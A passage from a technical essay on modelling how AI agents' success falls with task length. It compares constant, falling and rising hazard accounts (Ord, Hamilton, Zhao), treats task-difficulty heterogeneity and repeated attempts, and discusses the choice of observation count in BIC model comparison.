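which is Ord's half-life counted in steps instead of minutes. Near perfection, small gains matter enormously. At s = 0.5, a model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps, one with 99.5% has 138, and one with 99.9% has 693. A steady doubling of the horizon therefore needs smaller and smaller improvements in accuracy, so a benchmark made of short questions can suggest that progress is stalling when the length of work a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

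Sinha and colleagues assumed constant accuracy only for this calculation, and accuracy was not constant in their experiments. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% to produce that. The share of correct updates fell as the runs went on, and bigger models lasted longer mainly because their share fell more slowly.

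To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more errors when their own history contained more, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. Neither making the models larger nor just telling them to think step by step helped. But Qwen3 models that had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to learn to reason before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

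The hazard in Ord's model is the chance of a first fatal error, so much of the self-conditioning effect comes too late to count as evidence that the hazard rises. If any error is fatal, a model that sees its own mistakes has already failed. The relevant evidence is the models' accuracy when their history contained no errors. In that condition, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard did rise, but models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for a hundred turns. Self-conditioning can raise the hazard on tasks where some errors are harmless, because an early harmless error makes a fatal one more likely.

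Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could chain in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If every step had the same chance of error, those figures would mean one error in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would then be more than 99.9% accurate per step, so a test of single steps would show hardly any difference between them.

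Adding up numbers is very different from an agent's usual work. It has one correct path, any mistake makes the task fail, and the steps never get harder. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also examined annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of those failures resembled self-conditioning, though whether a step is wrong in those benchmarks is often a matter of opinion.

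Zhao gives a cleaner test of whether the hazard changes during a run, because it counts only first errors. If the average hazard is steady or falling, a model's chance of getting 48 steps right must be at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. On a chain of small calculations, even with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B fell 50 to 63 percentage points below that bound in two experiments, one of them run at two randomness settings. In the same test with 96 steps and 48, gpt-oss-20b fell 13 points below the bound. For both models, the hazard was much higher in the second half of a run than in the first.

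Other controlled studies also find that errors accumulate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) uses repetitive tasks with one right answer and finds that accuracy drops sharply at a certain length instead of decaying exponentially. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports that a constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, although accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. The falling accuracy is compatible with a constant hazard because the accuracy figures include steps taken after the first mistake, which don't affect the chance of finishing without one. Mittal's results deserve less weight because the models are mostly old and small, and the study's projections don't follow from its own formula. At the study's average step accuracy of 61%, the formula gives an eight-step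 task a 2% chance of success, but the study reports 42%.

All of these are artificial chains in which any mistake counts as failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis, with human annotators marking each run's first mistake. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the error. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

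The 30.5% rules out the strictest version of the chain, in which every subtask must succeed, but the hazard could still be constant. If agents make mistakes at a steady rate and a fixed share of those mistakes are fatal, then fatal mistakes also arrive at a steady, lower rate. This would not hold if the share changed over the run or differed between kinds of work, and Rahman and colleagues found the latter. Software agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because failing tests and error messages put them back on course. Computer-use agents noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck.

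### Hamilton's falling hazard

The experiments on artificial chains suggest a steady or rising hazard, but Gus Hamilton found a falling one when he fitted METR's data in January 2026. He already thought a constant hazard implausible, since few hazards elsewhere are constant. People's risk of death, for example, is high in infancy, low for decades and high again in old age. So he replaced Ord's exponential with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter κ lets the hazard rise or fall.

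Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton updated the analysis in February with METR's new data, which included results for Claude Opus 4.5, and the findings barely changed.

A Weibull hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). With κ = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of the hazard one hour in, and with κ = 0.37 it is 23%.

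| | Constant hazard, κ = 1 | Agent, κ = 0.6 | Person, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-minute task | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| Chance of surviving a second hour after surviving the first | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Success on a ten-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton reads this as good news about long tasks, because an agent that gets through the start of a task will probably get through the rest, rather than piling up errors until it fails. This would make sense if many failures come from misunderstanding the task or choosing a hopeless approach, since those mistakes happen early. People show the pattern more strongly. Hamilton takes this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes seldom fails later, while an agent makes random errors throughout.

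The hazard could also fall even if an agent cannot correct its own errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper on errors in generated text, argues that a small number of key tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) account for most of the risk, and that the others are nearly safe. If the number of key decisions in a task grows more slowly than the task's length, each additional hour contains fewer of them, and the chance of success decays more slowly than an exponential.

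For humans, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 that passes through 50% success at an hour and a half gives 22% at twelve hours. This agrees with Ord's reading by eye of a little over 20% from METR's plot. But the curve also implies that people fail about one in eight one-minute tasks, which seems like a lot for paid professionals. Some of those failures may have more to do with boredom or an unfamiliar tool than with the task, as Rein suggested. The 0.37 estimate also mixes people of different ability, so I would not read it as a measurement of how well one person corrects errors.

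Hamilton found no clear link between κ and capability. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, which the scale parameter accounts for, but their hazard did not fall any faster during a task. He compares this with Peto's paradox. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of repairing or removing damaged cells. Larger models show no sign of a similar improvement in correcting errors. If that is right, developers may have to train error correction deliberately instead of relying on scale to produce it.

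This is the weakest part of the analysis, and Hamilton warns against relying on it. He estimates two correlated parameters per model from limited data, so the risk of overfitting is high. The early models failed so often and so early that their curves contain little information about shape, and he considers GPT-2's κ uninterpretable. A link between κ and capability could easily exist without appearing in these estimates.

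### Why Ord changed his mind

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord within weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant hazard as his best guess because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't rely on the Weibull's better fit, since the exponential is a Weibull with κ fixed at 1 and so can never fit better than the Weibull.

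That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the models all attempted the same tasks. Any feature of METR's suite that lowers κ would lower it for every model. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have this effect even if the hazard within each task were constant. The result is good evidence against using the exponential curve to predict success rates on METR's suite, but much weaker evidence that the hazard falls as a task goes on, which is the claim in the title of Ord's essay.

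With κ below 1, agents should do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Ord's old rule put the 99% horizon at 1/70 of the 50% horizon, but the fraction falls to 1/110 with κ = 0.9 and to about 1/1,160 with κ = 0.6. Hamilton's range of κ for leading models therefore covers a tenfold difference in the 99% horizon. Ord describes the estimates as clustering around 0.6, which gives the shortest 99% horizon in that range.

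Ord could have given up the constant hazard and still used METR's logistic. Read as a survival curve, a logistic with β of 1 or less also has a hazard that falls throughout, and most of METR's fitted slopes are below 1. The two curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but Ord slightly favors the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He doesn't explain why. The Weibull is the standard generalization of a constant hazard, so anyone who already thinks of failure as a hazard will find it natural, though someone who starts from exam scoring has no such reason to prefer it.

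His preference has large consequences at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic's, but that gap depends heavily on the fitted shapes. In the earlier example of a one-hour agent with κ = 0.6, where the two curves have the same 50% horizon and the same steepness at that point, the gap is less than fivefold. With that κ, the gap would be twentyfold if the logistic slope were about 1.13 instead of 0.83. The factor of twenty therefore shouldn't be used as a general conversion rule. Ord concludes more broadly that nobody knows the 99% horizons with any confidence.

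Ord also reported a prediction of his that failed. Before METR released its data on Claude Opus 4.5, he had seen Hamilton's early results and felt quite sure that the model's κ would be close to the human one. Its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average, and a low κ produces that combination. At κ = 0.6 the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, while at κ = 0.37 it is 21 times as long. But Hamilton's estimate of κ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, and the model's scale parameter resembled the human value instead.

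Ord was puzzled and suspected noise. That seems likely, because METR's interval is wide even for the model's 50% horizon, and the shape of a curve is harder to estimate than its midpoint. Barry's experiment with Opus 4.6 also showed that the apparent shape of a strong agent's curve can depend heavily on a few easy tasks.

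## The case that success curves cannot show how agents fail

Hamilton and Ord both inferred a falling hazard from a curve of average success across many different tasks. Such a curve can have the shape a falling hazard would produce even if the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

### Fragile and sturdy tasks

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of fragile and sturdy tasks at every length. Its hazard is constant at 1 per hour on fragile tasks and 0.1 per hour on sturdy ones, so it completes 37% of one-hour fragile tasks and 90% of one-hour sturdy ones. An analyst who doesn't know about the two kinds of task sees only the average success rate at each length, and estimates a hazard from how quickly that average falls.

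| Human time | Average success | Share of successes that are fragile tasks | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 64% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 48% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 40% | 6% | 0.16 |
| 10 hours | 18% | almost none | 0.10 |

The apparent hazard is an average of 1 and 0.1, weighted by the shares in the third column. It starts at 0.55, halfway between them. By three hours the agent has failed nearly all the fragile tasks, so the average is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.1, or about 0.16. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and three-hour success rates has a κ of about 0.65, even though the hazard in this example is constant within each task. That κ is within Hamilton's range for leading models.

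Zhao traces this effect to a 1979 demography paper by James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard, which allowed for people differing in "frailty", a hidden multiplier on each person's risk of death. Vaupel and Yashin's *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985) collected examples of how such differences mislead. For instance, released prisoners become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, but this could happen even if none of them reformed. If four in five have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, the hazard among those still out falls from 0.05 towards 0.01 as the riskier people return to prison.

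Differences between individuals can also hide a rising hazard. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin reproduced this pattern with a model in which 95% of couples face a hazard that rises forever and 5% never divorce, so the fall need not mean that marriages get stronger after surviving a difficult period.

Ord raised the same possibility for AI agents in a footnote about tasks of differing difficulty, and it applies equally to Hamilton's later estimates of κ.

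METR's tasks seem to vary enough in difficulty for this to matter. Moss estimated how long an average task would have to be to match the difficulty of each task in the suite. For a sizable share of them, it was around 22 times their actual human time. Some of that spread is error in the human times, but GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, which suggests that the tasks also differ in real difficulty.

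### A typical task and a random task

The dispute between Moss and METR over 80% horizons also arose from differences in task difficulty. Moss calls the horizon for a task of average difficulty the "typical" horizon and the horizon for a randomly chosen task the "marginal" horizon. In Moss's model, the two are equal at 50%, where the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out, but they differ at 80%.

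For the newest agent in the original analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon was about five minutes. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. Moss thought five minutes sounded rather short but was willing to believe it, because it is hard to get the context and the intentions right on a first attempt.

METR's Thomas Kwa, who considered METR's method closer to the marginal definition, argued that errors in the human times and real differences in difficulty both flatten METR's curve. Correcting the errors would make the curve steeper and raise the 80% horizon from METR's figure to the true marginal one. Removing the differences in difficulty as well would raise it again, to the typical one. If Kwa is right, the marginal horizon should be longer than METR's 42 minutes, so five minutes is too short.

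The statistician who works with METR suggested the likely reason, which is that Moss's model treats tasks with badly guessed human times as unusually hard or easy. METR has both a guess and a real timing for some tasks, and he recalled hearing that only about 60% of those guesses were within a factor of three of the timing. The statistician's own model estimated the spread in difficulty from tasks that people had completed.

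Moss accepted that the human times needed their own model. But the public data include only one time per task, so the result would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons.

The marginal horizon is the relevant measure for a company that sends an agent a mixed queue of jobs. The typical horizon is closer to what happens on an individual task, but it still doesn't show whether the agent fails in the first ten minutes or the last ten.

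### How many hazards fit one curve

In November 2026, Zhao worked out exactly how much the success curve leaves undetermined about how agents fail. The simplest result is that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. METR's curve, which comes from exam scoring, can therefore be right about the average while Ord's half-life is right about each task.

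The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let λ be a task's constant hazard, and let it vary across tasks with the density h·e^(−hλ), so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Averaging the success rate e^(−λt) over all the tasks gives

S(t) = ∫ h·e^(−hλ) · e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t)

which is the logistic curve with horizon h and slope 1. It is also the curve Hilton derived by assuming that the single hardest step of a task decides the outcome. The same formula thus follows from steady failure on tasks of varying difficulty and from one make-or-break step, and no amount of data on average success could tell them apart.

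Zhao's second result lets the hazard rise or fall within tasks. Every task has the same kind of hazard, but a hidden difficulty Z multiplies it, so the chance of completing a task of human time t is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k is the within-task shape. As with κ, a value above 1 means a rising hazard and a value below 1 a falling one, but k describes what happens during a single task. Z varies from task to task in any way at all, as long as its distribution is the same at every length. Zhao proves that such a model can produce a logistic curve with slope β if, and only if, k is at least β. For a Weibull curve, k must be at least κ.

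The fitted slope β is a lower limit on k, because averaging over tasks can make a curve shallower but never steeper. This is easiest to see on very short tasks, where an individual task's failure rate is about Z · (t/s)^k. If k were smaller than β, then as tasks got shorter, the average failure rate would shrink faster than the failure rate on any task in the average, which is impossible.

If β is 0.8, the hazard could be falling slightly (with k between 0.8 and 1), constant, or rising, however steeply. A success curve steep enough to put β above 1 would show, within this model, that the hazard rises during tasks, but no logistic or Weibull curve can show that it falls. Hamilton's κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 are therefore only lower bounds on k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and very uneven difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

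Zhao's quick check for which case applies is whether the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true exactly when β is 1 or less. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratio was typically about a fifth, so a constant hazard is possible for the typical agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly at the threshold, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

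Whenever k is greater than β, Zhao's model needs a distribution of difficulty with an infinite mean, so some tasks must be extremely hard for their length. One could object that such a mixture is strange, but real task suites contain something similar. A ten-second question with a wrong answer key has an enormous hazard, and Barry's experiment with Opus 4.6 showed that a few failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten a fitted curve.

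Others had made the point less formally. According to Zhao, Pranay Mahendrakar argues in the preprint *Three hazards under one horizon* (October 2026) that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to the documentation for Ranadhir Ghosh's software HorizonKit, a better-fitting curve won't show which account is right, but repeated attempts or pooling might.

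### Passing the same task twice

METR already has the repeated attempts, and the fragile and sturdy tasks illustrate how they help. The chance of passing a one-hour task on both of two attempts is 14% for a fragile task and 82% for a sturdy one. The average is 48%, the same as the table above gives for a single attempt at a two-hour task.

The two success rates agree because the hazard is constant, so doing an hour of work twice is as risky as doing two hours in a row. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be riskier than a repeat of the first, and an agent would be more likely to pass the short task twice than the long one once. It would be less likely to do so if the hazard fell. Comparing the two success rates therefore shows whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. Zhao shows that this doesn't depend on the Weibull formula, provided the distribution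 of difficulty is the same at both lengths.

With the Weibull formula the comparison also gives k. Two independent successes on the same task have probability p², which doubles the exponent:

exp(−2Z · (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The equality holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for the average over Z. Plotted against log₂ of human time, the curve for two successes in two attempts is the single-attempt curve shifted left by 1/k. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, less if it rises and more if it falls.

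The three agents below have the same success curve, a logistic with β = 0.8. Each is attempting tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so a single attempt succeeds half the time.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Two successes are as hard as one on a task | Both attempts succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 times as long | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times as long | 36% | 64% |
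| 2 | Rises | 1.4 times as long | 43% | 57% |

Repeated attempts at a task agree more often when k is high because a sharply rising hazard gives each task an approximate cutoff, a length below which success is likely and above which it is unlikely. Averaging these steep success curves gives a shallow one only if the cutoffs vary widely between tasks. Most tasks of a given length are then well below or well above their cutoffs, so repeated attempts usually have the same result.

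Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results 83% of the time in METR's data. Zhao also cites a preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon becomes 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, on average, when an agent must succeed four times out of four. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, while the measured ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría presented the ratio as a gap in reliability and drew no conclusion about hazards.

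### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao estimated 1/k separately for each agent, using 33 agents from TH1.0 and 20 from TH1.1. A value of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a rising one. The method fits a logistic to the single-attempt results, then finds the shift that best matches the rate at which pairs of attempts both succeed. The intervals come from resampling task families.

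Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall. In the main analyses, which covered hundreds of combinations of agents and task selections, no agent had a 95% interval entirely above 1. As Zhao points out, this doesn't rule out a falling hazard, since many of the intervals include values both above and below 1.

For the strongest agents, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals were entirely below 1. The table shows, for several versions of the analysis, how many agents had such an interval. The totals vary because some agents had too little data for some versions.

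| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of attempts | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The estimate for GPT-5 on TH1.1 was 0.46 (interval 0.27 to 0.76). Passing a task twice was about as hard for GPT-5 as passing one that was 1.4 times as long, which implies a k of roughly 2.2.

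The second row covers attempts that METR launched together. These may share a server fault or produce nearly identical text, and either would make them agree for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Agreement indicates a rising hazard here, so this error would favor Zhao's finding. Zhao therefore grouped attempts with close start times and compared only attempts from different groups. All five TH1.0 agents still had intervals below 1. On TH1.1, only five agents had enough data for this comparison, and the intervals for two of them, Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6, extended above 1. Of these two, only Claude 4 Opus had an interval that also extended above 1 when Zhao compared all pairs of attempts.

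The last row is more worrying because, on TH1.1, no leading agent's interval stayed below 1 once Zhao removed the tasks whose human times are guesses. This may be partly because fewer tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates moved as well. Across all eligible TH1.1 agents, the median of 1/k was 0.66 using every task, 0.78 using only timed tasks and 0.98 using only guessed ones. Oddly, the median for the whole suite is lower than the median for either part, although the one for guessed tasks covers only 13 of the 20 agents.

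Zhao shows that pooling two sources of tasks can bias the estimate in either direction if their shares change with length. The shares do change in METR's suite, because people have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks. The mixture could plausibly explain the low estimates, but Zhao hasn't established what causes them. Random errors in the human times probably don't, since ordinary measurement noise would raise 1/k and make a rising hazard harder to find.

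The success curves give inconsistent results. On TH1.0, the fitted β was above 1 for both o3 and GPT-5, which in Zhao's model implies a rising hazard without any repeated attempts. On TH1.1, β was about 0.9 and 0.8 for the same two agents. How the agents fail presumably didn't change between the two releases, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks.

This is decent evidence against the claim that hazards fall, and much weaker evidence that they rise. The TH1.0 result is the more robust of the two, but it covers five agents that are no longer at the frontier. Zhao didn't repeat the comparison between batches with only the timed tasks. The two releases share 155 tasks, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

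An anonymous paper now under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), independently reached nearly the same conclusion. As Zhao describes it, the paper uses METR's repeated attempts to estimate the distribution of difficulty without assuming a formula for it, and gets corrected Weibull shapes above 1. This agreement is reassuring about the statistics, but both analyses use the same data and would both be wrong if METR's tasks broke the assumptions they share.

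Zhao's conclusions about rising hazards depend on these assumptions:

- Attempts at the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Comparing different batches removes only the correlation within a batch. Zhao found no sign that attempts in the same batch agreed more than others, but the test is weak. In simulations with an excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the problem at most 13% of the time.
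- Difficulty for a given length has the same distribution among short tasks and long ones.
- METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude didn't depend on the results. In one of Zhao's examples, repeating the harder long tasks more often turns a true 1/k of 1 into 1.14.
- The average success curve is a logistic. Zhao tried dropping this assumption, and the intervals became too wide to be informative.
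- The opening of a long task is as hard as the same steps would be if they were the whole task.

Zhao calls the last of these the prefix assumption, and it is the one that matters most.

### Whether a long task starts like a short one

METR sees whether agents finish one-hour tasks and whether they finish three-hour tasks, which are different tasks. It never sees an agent one hour into a three-hour task. Reading the success curve as a survival curve therefore assumes that an agent in the first hour of a three-hour task is in the same position as an agent doing a one-hour task.

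A task that takes a person three hours may be riskier for an agent from the first minute than a one-hour task, because it may come with a bigger codebase or longer instructions. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but proportional to the task's length: 0.1 per hour on a one-hour task, 0.2 on a two-hour task and 0.3 on a three-hour task. The agent then succeeds 90%, 67% and 41% of the time. Now suppose instead that the hazard rises steadily from zero during every task, reaching 0.2 per hour after one hour and 0.6 after three. The success rates are the same, because both models give a success rate of exp(−0.1t²) on a task of t hours.

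Repeated attempts don't help distinguish the two accounts, since both give each task the same chance of success. Both would yield an estimate of k = 2, although the agent in the first account never becomes more likely to fail as it works. The accounts differ only in how many agents are still on course partway through a task, which METR doesn't record. One hour into a three-hour task, the share is 74% in the first account and 90% in the second.

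Zhao proves a general version of this. Suppose an agent's chance of completing a task falls as the task gets longer. Then one can always construct a set of tasks that satisfies the prefix assumption and gives exactly the same end-of-task results, however many attempts there are. No statistical method that uses only those results can tell the real tasks from the constructed ones. The results can refute the assumption only in special cases, such as when lengthening a task makes the agent more likely to complete it. If longer tasks have harder openings, the assumption is false, but the success curve only gets steeper and doesn't reveal this.

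The anonymous paper describes a narrower form of the same problem. If difficulty grows as a power of task length, the estimated shape is the exponent plus the true within-task shape. In the example above, both are 1, so the analyst estimates a shape of 2.

Zhao's estimate of k, around 2 for several leading agents, therefore has two possible explanations. Those agents may become more prone to failure as they work, perhaps because errors build up, or a task's difficulty may grow faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao doesn't choose between them for METR's tasks. But the second is a real possibility, because in Zhao's controlled experiments two open models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps were part of a longer task.

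### Retries and checkpoints

A success curve can still predict success. If a forecaster wants to know how often an agent will complete four-hour tasks drawn from a pool like METR's, the average success rate at four hours is the right number, regardless of how the failures happen. Not knowing how the agent fails becomes a problem when someone wants to change the way it works.

A success curve cannot show how much retries would help. For an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks, a second attempt at each leaves the success rate at 50% if the agent always passes the same half, but raises it to 75% if every attempt is an independent coin toss. Both cases fit the same curve. Running each task several times distinguishes them directly, without assumptions about hazards or openings, and the high agreement between attempts in METR's data suggests that retries would help much less than the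 coin-toss calculation implies. Retries also help only if someone can recognize which attempt succeeded.

Checkpoints are harder to assess. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a long task. A manager splits the task in half, has a person check the work at the midpoint, and starts a fresh agent on the second half only if the first half is correct. If each half behaves like the first half of the original task, Zhao's formula gives the chance that both halves succeed on the first try.

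- With k = 0.8, it falls to 16%, because the fresh agent has to go through the dangerous early stage again.
- With k = 1, it stays at 20%. The checkpoint still has some value, since a failure in the second half no longer wastes the first.
- With k = 2, it rises to 45%, because the fresh agent never reaches the most dangerous stretch.

All three values of k are compatible with a logistic curve whose β is 0.8. Even a reliable estimate of k = 2 from repeated attempts wouldn't justify expecting a 45% chance of success. If long tasks are harder from the start because the agent has to read so much material, splitting the task helps only if each half requires less reading. If both halves still require the whole codebase, the manager's checkpoint leaves the chance of success at 20%.

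Vaupel and Yashin warned policymakers about the same mistake, writing that population rates can mislead when an intervention depends on how individuals respond. A parole board that saw reoffending fall with time might decide that supervision matters only in the first years. That would be wrong if the parolees who had not reoffended were low-risk all along and the high-risk ones needed supervision for as long as they were free.

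## Whether fit statistics favour one curve

Even a forecaster who cares only about success rates, and not about how agents fail, has to choose a curve. The natural way to choose is by how well each curve fits METR's data. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves this way, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models.

### What BIC approximates

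A curve's likelihood, L, is the probability it gives to the passes and fails that actually happened, with its parameters set to make that probability as high as possible. Comparing likelihoods alone could never favor the exponential over the Weibull, which includes it as a special case. BIC therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters (not the within-task shape from Zhao's model) and n is the number of observations. A lower score is better.

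*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) derives the penalty from a Bayesian argument. An analyst gives each model a prior probability, spreads that probability over the model's possible parameter values, and picks the model that is most probable given the data. This choice depends on each model's average likelihood over all those values rather than its maximum likelihood. An extra parameter lowers the average because most of its values fit badly. The range of values that fit well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each parameter multiplies the average by roughly 1/√n. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 turns that factor into a penalty of ln n per parameter.

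Schwarz proved this for independent observations from a fairly simple class of models. The formula drops a remainder that stays bounded as n grows but doesn't shrink to zero. BIC is meant to approximate the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one model against another. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, note that because of the remainder, BIC's approximation is generally wrong even in very large samples, though they still find it useful as a rough guide. Their scale uses twice the log of the Bayes factor, which the difference in BIC approximates. A value of 0 to 2 is barely worth mentioning, 2 to 6 is positive evidence, 6 to 10 is strong, and above 10 is very strong.

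The approximation is much better when one model is a special case of the other and the analyst's prior is a bell curve centered on the simpler model's value, with as much information as a single observation. For comparing the exponential with the Weibull, the prior would be centered on κ = 1. This improvement isn't guaranteed when comparing the logistic with the Weibull, since neither is a special case of the other.

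### Seven models each

Hamilton (2026) found that BIC favored the Weibull for seven language models and the logistic for seven. BIC slightly favored the logistic when he fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates all the agents' curves together so that each estimate draws on the others. He concluded that the two curves fit about equally well.

Both curves have two parameters, so BIC's complexity penalty is the same for each, and Hamilton's comparison depends only on their likelihoods. A small difference in BIC wouldn't mean much, because the remainder that Schwarz's formula drops could easily be as large.

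The even split also gives less information than 14 independent trials would, because all the models attempted the same tasks. Counting wins treats a BIC difference of 0.1 the same as one of 10.

### What counts as one observation

The Weibull has one more parameter than the exponential, so it has the lower BIC only if it raises 2 ln L by more than ln n. It isn't obvious whether n should be the number of task families, tasks or runs. METR's current suite has about 80 task families and 228 tasks, and about eight attempts at each task give each agent roughly 1,800 runs.

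| What counts as an observation | n | ln n | If the Weibull raises 2 ln L by 6, BIC favors | Implied prior spread of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task family | 80 | 4.4 | Weibull, by 1.6 | 0.9 |
| A task | 228 | 5.4 | Weibull, by 0.6 | 1.5 |
| A run | 1,800 | 7.5 | Exponential, by 1.5 | 4.2 |

The same improvement in fit can thus favor either curve. Kass and Raftery warn analysts to determine n carefully. For pass-or-fail data, they count every trial, which here means every run, but that advice suits independent trials. They also mention survival analyses that count only deaths, which here would mean counting only failed runs.

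The last column gives the standard deviation of the one-observation prior on κ under each choice, for an agent whose κ has a standard error of 0.1. It equals 0.1 × √n. If each run counts as an observation, the prior is so wide that it puts a 41% chance on κ being negative, which would mean that agents do better on longer tasks. That is implausible, so a penalty of 7.5 seems too harsh on the Weibull.

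Ord gave up the constant hazard because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. For a single model, a significant κ isn't enough for BIC to favour a varying hazard. An estimate that just reaches the 5% threshold is 1.96 standard errors from 1 and raises 2 ln L by about 3.8, which is less than any penalty in the table. The estimate would have to be 2.1 to 2.7 standard errors from 1, depending on n.

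Repeated attempts at a task also distort the likelihood, because they often have the same result. If each task had eight attempts and all eight always had the same result, the data would contain only 228 separate results per agent, and an analyst who treated the runs as independent would multiply every difference in ln L by eight. A BIC difference of 8 between the logistic and the Weibull would then look like strong evidence when the real difference was 1.

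METR partly avoids this problem by fitting its curve to each task's success rate, so a task with more attempts doesn't count for more. But it also weights tasks by the size of their family. The quantity it maximizes is therefore only proportional to a log-likelihood, and an analyst has to decide how much independent information the data contain before putting it into the BIC formula.

### Few tasks separate the curves

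The logistic and the Weibull make almost the same predictions where METR has most of its useful data. Attempts near the 50% point most constrain a curve's position, so the two curves are close together there. In Hamilton's plot for GPT-4o, the two fits look nearly identical over most of the range, but at 103 minutes their predicted success rates differ greatly in relative terms.

The earlier example of a one-hour agent, with β = 0.83 and κ = 0.6, shows how little the middle of the range contributes. Suppose the logistic is exactly right. If it predicts success with probability p and the Weibull with probability q, each independent attempt raises the expected difference in 2 ln L by

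2 · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The last column below shows how many attempts are needed for the expected difference to reach 6, the threshold for strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale.

| Human time | Logistic | Weibull | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 99.0% | 97.5% | 510 |
| 15 minutes | 76% | 74% | 2,700 |
| 30 minutes | 64.0% | 63.3% | 26,000 |
| 2 hours | 36% | 35% | 14,000 |
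| 4 hours | 24% | 20% | 760 |
| 10 hours | 13% | 6% | 110 |

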